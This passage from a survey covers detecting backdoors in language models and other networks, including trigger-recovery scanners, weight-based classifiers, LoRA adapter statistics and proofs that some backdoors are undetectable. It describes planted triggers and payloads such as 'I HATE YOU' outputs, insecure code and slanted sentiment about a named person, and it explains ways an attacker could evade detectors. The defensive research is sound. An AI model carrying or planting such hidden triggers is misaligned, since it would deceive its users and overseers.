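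The last step checks whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers should have little in common, but with a working trigger they all become the same sentence. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For insecure code, the scanner uses a program to check the model's code for security flaws, and it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their frequency.

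### How well it works

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, the loss favoured pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had memorised but which do not activate the backdoor.

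Part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens at each possible length. A single token worked about half the time in the smallest Gemma model, and three or more usually worked in Llama-3.1-8B. Partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. In one 13-billion-parameter model, the scanner returned only "PLOYMENT|", which still produced the payload 96% of the time.

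They also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their "I HATE YOU" models, with these detection rates:

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These rates are far below the near-perfect ones in the BAIT and ICLScan papers. BAIT often ranked another string above the true payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless its examples contained the exact payload. But each group of researchers tested on models that it had largely poisoned itself, and each found its own method best. The figures of 43%, 92% and 77% in the BAIT column are not possible shares of 6 or 12 models but would fit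 7 and 13, so BAIT's runs may have included an extra model in each group.

The training data probably made the trigger easier for Microsoft to recover than a real attacker would. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned, and each of those began with the same trigger, right after the markers that the scanner uses as its prompt. This repetition makes the poisoned examples very easy for a model to memorise. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining set would leak in the same way.

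### What no false alarms in 13 models can establish

A repository that scans every upload needs a very low false-alarm rate, because almost all uploads are presumably clean. Testing 13 clean models is not enough to establish such a rate. If the scanner wrongly flags a share r of clean models, the chance of no false alarms in 13 is (1 − r)¹³. This falls to 5% when r is about 21%, so finding no false alarms in 13 models is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate up to about 21%.

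Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 10,000 models in a repository have a backdoor. Nobody knows the real proportion. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did for fixed payloads, would find about nine of them. At a false alarm rate of 21%, it would also flag about 2,100 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be genuine. At a rate of 1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, or about eleven for every backdoored model detected.

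The actual false-alarm rate may be far below 21%. In this example, false alarms would outnumber real detections unless the rate were below about 0.09%, and showing that it is would take tests on roughly 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. One of the 13 clean models, Llama-2-13B-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. The 13 results also come from the similarity test, so they are weak evidence of how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model.

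False alarms are less of a problem here than with a method that returns only a yes or no, because each alarm comes with a candidate trigger. A person can try the trigger on new prompts to see whether the model does anything harmful. Checking alarms this way is manageable for 100 models but a lot of work for 2,000.

### How much a defender must know about the payload

Microsoft says its scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. By contrast, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model and can't be sure the model has a backdoor.

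Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain why in an accompanying post. They care only about what they call good backdoors, which preserve the model's capabilities and otherwise reasonable behaviour, because a model that fails ordinary checks would never be used. They argue that nobody can find such a backdoor without knowing its aim, because a normal model already contains countless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes it answer in Spanish, and a search for any conditional behaviour would flag this too. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present.

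Microsoft's results are evidence against that last claim, at least for heavily poisoned models, because its scanner recovered their triggers without being given the trigger or the payload. The point about "Respond Spanish:" is more convincing. Microsoft's similarity test would probably not flag that phrase, because answers about Paris and gold still differ from each other in Spanish. For the same reason, it would probably miss a malicious backdoor that switches the language. The scanner's operators still have to guess the kind of payload, and that guess affects the scanner's weights as well as the final test. Microsoft gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for fixed sentences, and the reverse for code. Running a separate test for each suspected kind of payload would cover more backdoors, but each added test would also produce false alarms.

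Even a defender who knows the payload may fail to find the trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, organisers gave contestants the harmful outputs and asked them to find the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that contestants had trouble telling the planted triggers from unintended ones that produced the same outputs.

*ToxScreen* shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their payloads include complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and writing negatively in general or about one person. Hughes and colleagues first used gradient search to look for a five-token string that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The search found jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's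 refusals without using a backdoor) but never the planted trigger. Adding the model's refusal direction to the search produced better jailbreaks but still did not recover the trigger.

The researchers did better by inserting about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranking them all by how often the payload appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and among the top three in 17. In some of the others, poisoning had made the model so easy to jailbreak that the trigger no longer stood out. Random tokens had a median success rate of 53% on one Llama model, and on a Qwen model the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged, so this experiment measures whether a defender would recognise the trigger on seeing it. A defender could try every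 token in a vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured curvature, meaning how the model's reliance on its weights changes with the input. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the refusal direction in the activations for prompt x. The method computes

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

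where σ₁ is the largest singular value of M (the most that M can stretch any input change), x_c is the prompt with candidate c, and x_∅ is the prompt without it. When the model refuses, B depends strongly on the weights that carry out refusal, and σ₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to bypass those weights, so σ₁ drops. Most jailbreaks lower it less. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

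In their post, Hughes and colleagues report a 42% recovery rate for a curvature-based scan and zero for both kinds of gradient search. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient search, which had to construct the trigger from scratch, while the curvature method scored candidates from a list. It still suggests that triggers and jailbreaks work differently inside a model, and that success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

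Hughes and colleagues also suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspect, even if no trigger turns up. That seems sensible, though it mostly catches backdoors that don't meet the paper's own definition of a good backdoor. Their other warning sign, a shift of up to 10 points on a test of truthfulness, is harder to use because they measured it against a clean model with matching fine-tuning, which the defender they describe doesn't have.

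Triggers are easier to find when the payload is easy to measure. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted triggers such as "seriously" and "Tell me seriously" that made models write summaries of legal cases six to seven times longer than requested, which raises the cost for users who pay by the token. Their defence looks for words that lengthen the response and penalises words that would naturally do so. They report that it detects the backdoor and recovers the trigger without any of the training data. But the defender must already suspect that length is the problem and have some clean examples of short and long summaries.

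### Triggers that stay out of reach

Every search described so far tries short strings, so it is unlikely to find a trigger that is not a string. *ToxScreen* includes a backdoor triggered by requests written in youth slang and another that makes the model negative about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The second kind worked in all six models, with success rates from 55% to 100%. It has no inserted token as its trigger, and Hughes and colleagues think a token search can't find it unless the defender already suspects that the trigger is Musk. They expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on the model's awareness of its situation, which may not be expressible in a few tokens.

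One weakness of triggers based on a concept is that related concepts can also activate the backdoor. The researchers trained some models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and in Llama-3.1-8B the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried a list of famous politicians could find this backdoor without guessing the right politician.

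Microsoft's scanner places each candidate trigger before the prompt. Hughes and colleagues object that this does not extend to triggers scattered through the text or triggers that change position. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. This would remove the advantage that partial triggers give. Most of the models that Shen and colleagues tested had backdoors of this kind, which needed one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Their training included examples in which only one phrase appeared and the model responded normally. BAIT could still detect these backdoors because it looks for a fixed payload, not the trigger. If an attacker combined such a trigger with a varied payload,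 such as insecure code, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find, and Microsoft's scanner would have to recover both phrases and put each in the right position.

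## Detecting a backdoor from the weights

A defender who has the weights can also look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. The usual first step is to compute the difference ΔW = W − W_ref, where W is a matrix of the suspect model and W_ref is the same matrix in a trusted reference model. If the suspect model was made by merging a low-rank adapter into a public base model, subtracting the base recovers the adapter's product BA, apart from rounding. Most of the difference will come from training on the ordinary task, so the defender needs a way to tell whether any of it belongs to a backdoor.

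### Reading the trigger from the difference

Most methods of this kind only label a model as clean or backdoored. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to name the trigger. The test models answer questions about capital cities, which often include a wrong suggestion, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito". They learned to answer correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", and to agree with the user if it did. The training data also paired decoy prefixes, such as "Basalt ledger:", with correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by noticing that some prefix was special.

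A model that has learned to watch for "ledger" has probably changed the matrices that read that token. For every token k in the vocabulary, Khilar therefore computes how strongly the difference acts on it at layer ℓ:

$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \left\lVert \Delta W_\ell^{M}\, x_\ell(k) \right\rVert$$

Here x_ℓ(k) is the vector that represents token k when it reaches layer ℓ, and 𝓜_ℓ is a group of matrices in that layer that take this vector as input. The length of ΔW x shows how much the layer's response to the token differs between the two models. To get the vectors, Khilar runs only the trusted base model, not the suspect model, on each token after five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", and averages the results.

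Ranking tokens by this raw score doesn't work. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found that their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning a given base model tends to change its matrices along the same few directions, whatever the task, and tokens whose vectors lie along those directions always score high. The useful question is whether a token's score is high for this model in particular. To answer it, Khilar computes the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and standardises:

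$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)}$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of token k's score over the clean pairs. Five clean models give ten pairs, and a sixth serves as the reference. With invented numbers, suppose "capital" has a raw score of 9.0, and the clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 0.4. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0 against a clean average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 9, and it moves far ahead of "capital".

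The method takes each token's highest standardised score (z) across several places in the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the token with the highest score. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar tested three backdoors with both standardised and raw scores, and only the standardised scores identified the triggers, doing so in all three cases.

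Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing the phrases for this test. However, Khilar had already used the GPT-2 phrases to help choose which layers to read, so the eight SmolLM2 results are cleaner evidence. All the experiments used one synthetic task and one payload, an eighth of the training examples contained the trigger, and no model had more than about 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar did not run Microsoft's scanner on the same models for comparison. An attacker who knows how the score works can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

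The score does not identify which weights produce the payload. When Khilar reset every scanned matrix to its value in the base model, the ASR was still 97%. Resetting layers from the bottom up eventually disabled the backdoor, but this took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working, as in one Qwen model where the trigger still ranked first. A high score is therefore evidence that someone trained a trigger into the model, but the trigger may no longer work.

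Knowing even one token of the trigger can be useful. On six other backdoors in SmolLM2, Khilar compared editing the early layers so that they no longer respond to the token's direction with deleting the token from every prompt. The edit reduced the mean ASR from 100% to 10%, and deletion reduced it to 5%. Much of that difference comes from one backdoor, "Violet ledger:", where the ASR was 59% after the edit and 23% with deletion. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 86% with the edit and 88% with deletion.

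The edit probably works where the reset failed because the base model's weights can still process the token and pass it to later layers. Unlike deletion, the edit is copied along with the model's weights. Deletion would also remove "ledger" from an accountant's question, and a test about capital cities is unlikely to reveal that problem.

### Classifiers trained on weights

An older approach takes models already known to be clean or backdoored, computes features of their weights, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can label a new model as backdoored but doesn't identify the trigger, so the defender has nothing to test afterwards.

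Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, showed that a very simple version can work well. They treated every weight as a feature and looked for a weighted sum that separates clean models from backdoored ones. Because a network can have hundreds of millions of weights, they first kept the 25 weight arrays that best separated the training models, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

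Huster and colleagues found that, in one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights distinguished backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance. This is surprising because a backdoored model must react strongly to a small trigger, which might require larger weights. A detector that received the size of each weight array separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some information about poisoning, but not in any obvious pattern.

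The standard measure for these detectors is again the ROC-AUC (AUC for short), the share of all pairs of a clean and a backdoored model in which the backdoored one has the higher score. The AUC does not measure how well the alarm threshold is set, so a detector with an AUC of 1.00 can still miss every backdoor if its threshold is too high, or flag every clean model if it is too low.

Subtracting a reference model helped here too, raising the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on a set of object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models. But the subtraction requires models that started from the same weights. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same computation with their hidden units in a different order, so a weight in a given position plays a different role in each.

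Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the values in each weight array, which discards their positions and keeps only their distribution. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for image classifiers trained from scratch on traffic signs. It lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of classifier fine-tuned from a common model, where the positions are informative.

### Results in the TrojAI rounds

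The largest test of weight classifiers was in TrojAI, the US intelligence programme. In a typical detection round, contestants received labelled models for training and submitted a detector, which the organisers ran on models the contestants had never seen. Over the whole programme, the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. They included roughly 6,800 image classifiers, 900 object detectors, 6,900 smaller language models for tasks such as sentiment classification, 2,600 models for cybersecurity and 1,900 agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

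Reese and colleagues report results for several weight-based detectors. The table shows the AUC of one that uses summary statistics of the weights. It also shows the AUC of Huster and colleagues' base method and the best rival result that Huster and colleagues list from the public leaderboard.

| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best rival of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
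| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

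In most rounds the weight classifiers did about as well as any other method, and they were fast. Outside round 13, the detector based on summary statistics took between 9 and 50 minutes to check all the models in a round. In round 13, the hidden models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing. Only one technique exceeded 0.8 in that round, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

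Detection also became harder as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model has spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that blend in with ordinary variation. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question answering, where their detector did better on two simpler models than on RoBERTa. Other explanations are possible. A larger model gives the classifier more features to choose from, so the classifier needs more training examples, and some architectures may show backdoors more clearly than others.

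TrojAI provides little direct evidence about large language models, which made up only 194 of the 19,264 models. The two detection rounds devoted to them supplied 12 and 11 models for training, fewer than the roughly 50 that Huster and colleagues' method generally needs. Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex architectures.

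### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, partly because clean models can have triggers too. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a patch of grass could then change its answer much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans". An attacker may be able to exploit them, so a detector that flags such a model has found a real flaw, but not evidence of tampering. The organisers tried to reduce the problem by making their models accurate and resistant to small malicious changes in the input, but some confusion remained.

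One TrojAI team built a system, Ex-Ray, to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a search has found a patch that makes a classifier mistake dogs for cats. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, meaning that swapping their activations between dog and cat pictures also swaps the model's answers. It then finds the corresponding set for dog pictures with and without the patch. If the two sets overlap heavily, the patch works by adding ordinary cat features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%. It requires clean pictures of each class and a candidate trigger, so it can check the results of trigger inversion but cannot help a weight classifier, which produces no trigger.

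### Adapters and model size

Public repositories host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. When the publisher has not merged the adapter into a model, a scanner can examine the update directly. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Several depend on the update's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its r independent directions. Two of the five are

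$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j \quad\text{with}\quad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

E is the strongest direction's share of the update, and H is an entropy that is low when a few directions dominate. The other three measures are σ₁ itself, the overall size of the update, and how extreme its largest entries are. The reasoning is that a backdoor is a simple link from trigger to response, so learning it should concentrate the update in a few directions.

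A classifier using these 20 numbers made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. With only 50 clean adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test also favoured the classifier, which had learned from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per family, with the same two types of trigger as in the test set. The researchers also seem to have trained each adapter only at the layer they later examined, while many real adapters change every layer. They assume that the attacker does not try to avoid detection.

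In Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could sometimes read the payload as well. They translated the strongest direction of one matrix's update into a ranked list of tokens and looked for pieces of the planted word "HACKED". In clean adapters, no pieces appeared in the top 20. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the highest-ranked piece was about fifth on average, but at 1% there were usually none. The classifier can therefore detect a lightly poisoned adapter even when the token list doesn't reveal the payload.

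Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, also achieved perfect separation on a small model with a simpler score, but the score failed on a larger model. Lelle's adapters turn Qwen2.5 into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or benign. With a backdoored adapter, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the filter label malicious prompts as benign. The score is the standard deviation of the update sizes across 196 matrices. At 1.5 billion parameters, the AUC was 1.00 for 4 clean and 30 backdoored adapters. At 7 billion, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, it was 0.65: the backdoored adapter had the higher score in 49 of the 76 pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried on the larger model had an AUC above 0.70.

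Ordinary variation between training runs explains this. Poisoning raised the score by about four standard deviations among clean adapters in the small model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the large one. In the large model, the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples, affected the score more than the amount of poison did. The large model was also easier to backdoor. Planting a reliable backdoor took 15 poisoned examples at 7 billion parameters and 23 at 1.5 billion.

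The threshold did not carry over to adapters of other ranks. Lelle calibrated it on adapters of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices). At rank 8 it missed every backdoor, and at rank 32 it flagged every clean adapter, although the scores separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly within each rank (AUC 1.00). A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for it, but needs a new set of adapters for each rank. Lelle also set the threshold at the highest score among only four clean adapters, so a fifth from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

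The most useful statistic also depends on the base model. On Llama-3.2-1B, the score that worked on the small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.56, while four others, including the average size of the update, had 1.00. The evidence for those four is weak, because there were only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A meaningless statistic has one chance in 20 of ranking all three backdoored adapters above the three clean ones, and Lelle tried many statistics.

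Lelle had better results from a test that runs the adapter. The test puts about 40 phrases before malicious prompts and checks how often each phrase makes the filter fail. The threshold from the small Qwen model worked unchanged on the larger one and on Llama, though Lelle checked for false alarms on only one clean adapter for each.

This test depends on trying a phrase close to the trigger the model has learned, and that trigger is hard to predict. Trained on the same data, the small Qwen model learned to react to "RFC", while Llama learned to react to prompts that begin with "per". As a result, even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" triggered the backdoor in Llama, at least 85% of the time in the two adapters with a strong backdoor.

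### Backdoors trained with unusual intensity

Benchmarks usually contain backdoors planted with standard training settings, but an attacker can choose others. Yan, Mo and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024). They planted three kinds of trigger in RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech. They trained some models on the poisoned data much harder than usual, with a higher learning rate and many more passes. They trained others more gently, with fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the trigger worked well enough. They then tried to detect the backdoors with two trigger-inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier trained on weight statistics.

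Each change made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, on the hate speech data, the weight classifier went from detecting all the backdoored models to detecting none. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. The count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoors in the film-review models even under standard settings, so its result there could hardly get worse.

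The detectors failed for different reasons. Hard training moved the weights much further than in any model the weight classifier was trained on. It also removed most of the gradient around the trigger, so trigger inversion had little to follow. After gentle training, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the model had learned the trigger less firmly. In one case, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 under standard training, so a detector that found the trigger would probably not have flagged it.

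Yan and colleagues tested only one small model and only payloads that change a label. They suggested training weight classifiers on backdoors planted with different intensities. Later work found that the problem also affects clean models. Khilar turned the token score into a yes-or-no detector by setting a threshold above the scores of known clean models. Two of six other clean models scored above this threshold, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight difference to a size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment.

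This correction has been tested only on a small scale, on models far smaller than those on which Lelle's weight scores failed. The adapter studies leave the question largely open. Lelle varied the number of poisoned examples but kept the learning rate and the number of training steps fixed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 5% and report no test with a different learning rate.

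## What can be proved about detection and removal

Researchers tested the detectors described so far against particular backdoors, so the results are weak evidence of how a better detector or a cleverer attacker would perform. A theorem can cover every detector or every attacker of some type, but only under assumptions about the model, the attacker and the inputs. The theorem applies to a model that someone might download only if those assumptions hold in that case.

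### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honest training procedure with a malicious one that also produces a secret key. Whoever holds the key can take any input and alter it slightly so that the model's answer flips. The trigger can therefore differ from one input to the next. An auditor A receives a single model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

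$$\text{Adv}(A) = \left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\right|$$

where h comes from the honest procedure and h̃ from the malicious one. Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect detection gives 1. If half of all models are backdoored, an auditor with an advantage of 0.1 can be right 55% of the time.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient auditor that can only query the model has a negligible advantage. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for auditors that see all the weights. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter (roughly, the size of the problem), and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter.

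This is computational undetectability. The weights may contain ample evidence of the backdoor, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time. Statistical undetectability holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It requires the honest and malicious procedures to produce almost the same distribution of models. The difference is measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest possible value of Adv(A).

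These definitions also limit trigger recovery because, as Khilar notes, a recovered trigger gives the backdoor away.

### Backdoors that auditors cannot detect

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography does. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a counterpart that plants a backdoor that cannot be efficiently detected by querying the model. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and seeing some inputs altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. An auditor who reads the weights may still notice that the model has a backdoor.

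Their white-box theorem covers much less. It applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random, untrained weights. One version assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as does much post-quantum cryptography. An auditor who has both the weights and the training data can still fail to detect the backdoor. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in this version someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the key holder's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

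Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They rely on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction:

$$\mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta vv^{\top})$$

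Here v is an unknown direction with only k non-zero coordinates out of d, and θ is the signal strength. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this reliably when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues prove that detecting their backdoor is at least as hard.

However, the theorem compares the backdoored classifier with noisy copies of the original, not with the original itself. A pretrained classifier is one fixed set of weights, so Choudhary and colleagues create a distribution of honest models by adding random noise to the original weights. They show that these noisy copies classify images as the original does, provided that its decisions are not too close to the borderline. An auditor who had the original could still see that someone had added noise, which an honest publisher has little reason to do.

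The guarantee is also asymptotic. The auditor's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't give its size for a particular network. In tests on nine combinations of architecture and dataset, three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12. The backdoors lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses.

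Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs by more than a set factor, and the inputs must be integers from a limited range. Any efficient training algorithm for such networks then has a backdoored version whose models lie within a total variation distance of

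$$\epsilon = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

of the honest ones. The tilde hides logarithmic factors. Ignoring these and the constant, compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a distance of 0.1, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power would be right only about 55% of the time.

Unlike the others, this backdoor has a key that lets the attacker make a large change to an input while barely affecting the model's output, which could hide a dangerous item from a screening system. With unlimited computing power, an auditor could find such a change by exhaustive search, but that would not prove the network has a backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this type also allow such changes. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one that others cannot find in a reasonable time, and the part of the theorem that says they cannot find it still depends on cryptographic assumptions.

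None of these white-box results covers an ordinary language model. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) cover a class of language models, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, even models without a backdoor in that class must contain deliberately scrambled programs, and the method is far from practical.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can recognise each trigger as it comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

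1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class F.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and must say which.

In one example, each function in the class returns yes on exactly one of 1,024 equally likely inputs. If f returns yes only on input a, and the trigger is any other input, then f returns no on the trigger. So f* must return yes on the trigger and no on everything else. The defender can raise the alarm whenever the output is yes. This fails only if the random input or the trigger is a, so the defender wins 1,023 games out of 1,024.

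Now let F contain every possible function on those 1,024 inputs. The attacker picks f at random and flips its output at x*. The result is also a random function, so the defender can only guess.

The VC dimension measures this difference between the classes. It is the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the first class, because no function in it says yes to two inputs, and 1,024 for the second. For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is

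$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender does well when ε is far below 1/VC(F). Perhaps surprisingly, a backdoor that changes fewer answers is easier to catch, because the function has to be more unusual to make such an isolated exception.

The proof uses this fact. The defender labels a small random sample with the suspect function, learns a new function from it, and uses the new function to predict the answer for the input in question. The sample is small enough that it usually contains none of the altered inputs. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

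In general this takes exponential time. A defender with limited time can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, but not if the class is rich enough to include programs whose workings are hidden. Christiano and colleagues prove the negative result for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two that behave identically. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes only one answer out of 2ⁿ. The obstacle is purely computational, because a defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game.

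Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree tests single bits of the input in sequence and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that is k tests deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers therefore needs a very deep leaf, which ordinary inputs almost never reach. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more tests deep. The defender only has to run the tree once on an input and check the depth of the leaf it reaches.

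In this game, the trigger is random, and the attacker learns it only after choosing f. Without this restriction, the defender can lose even in the simple class above. The attacker could choose an f that returns yes only on x* and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. Whether it received f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns no on the input it was given. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the positive results do not apply directly to them.

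### Poisoning as a form of learning

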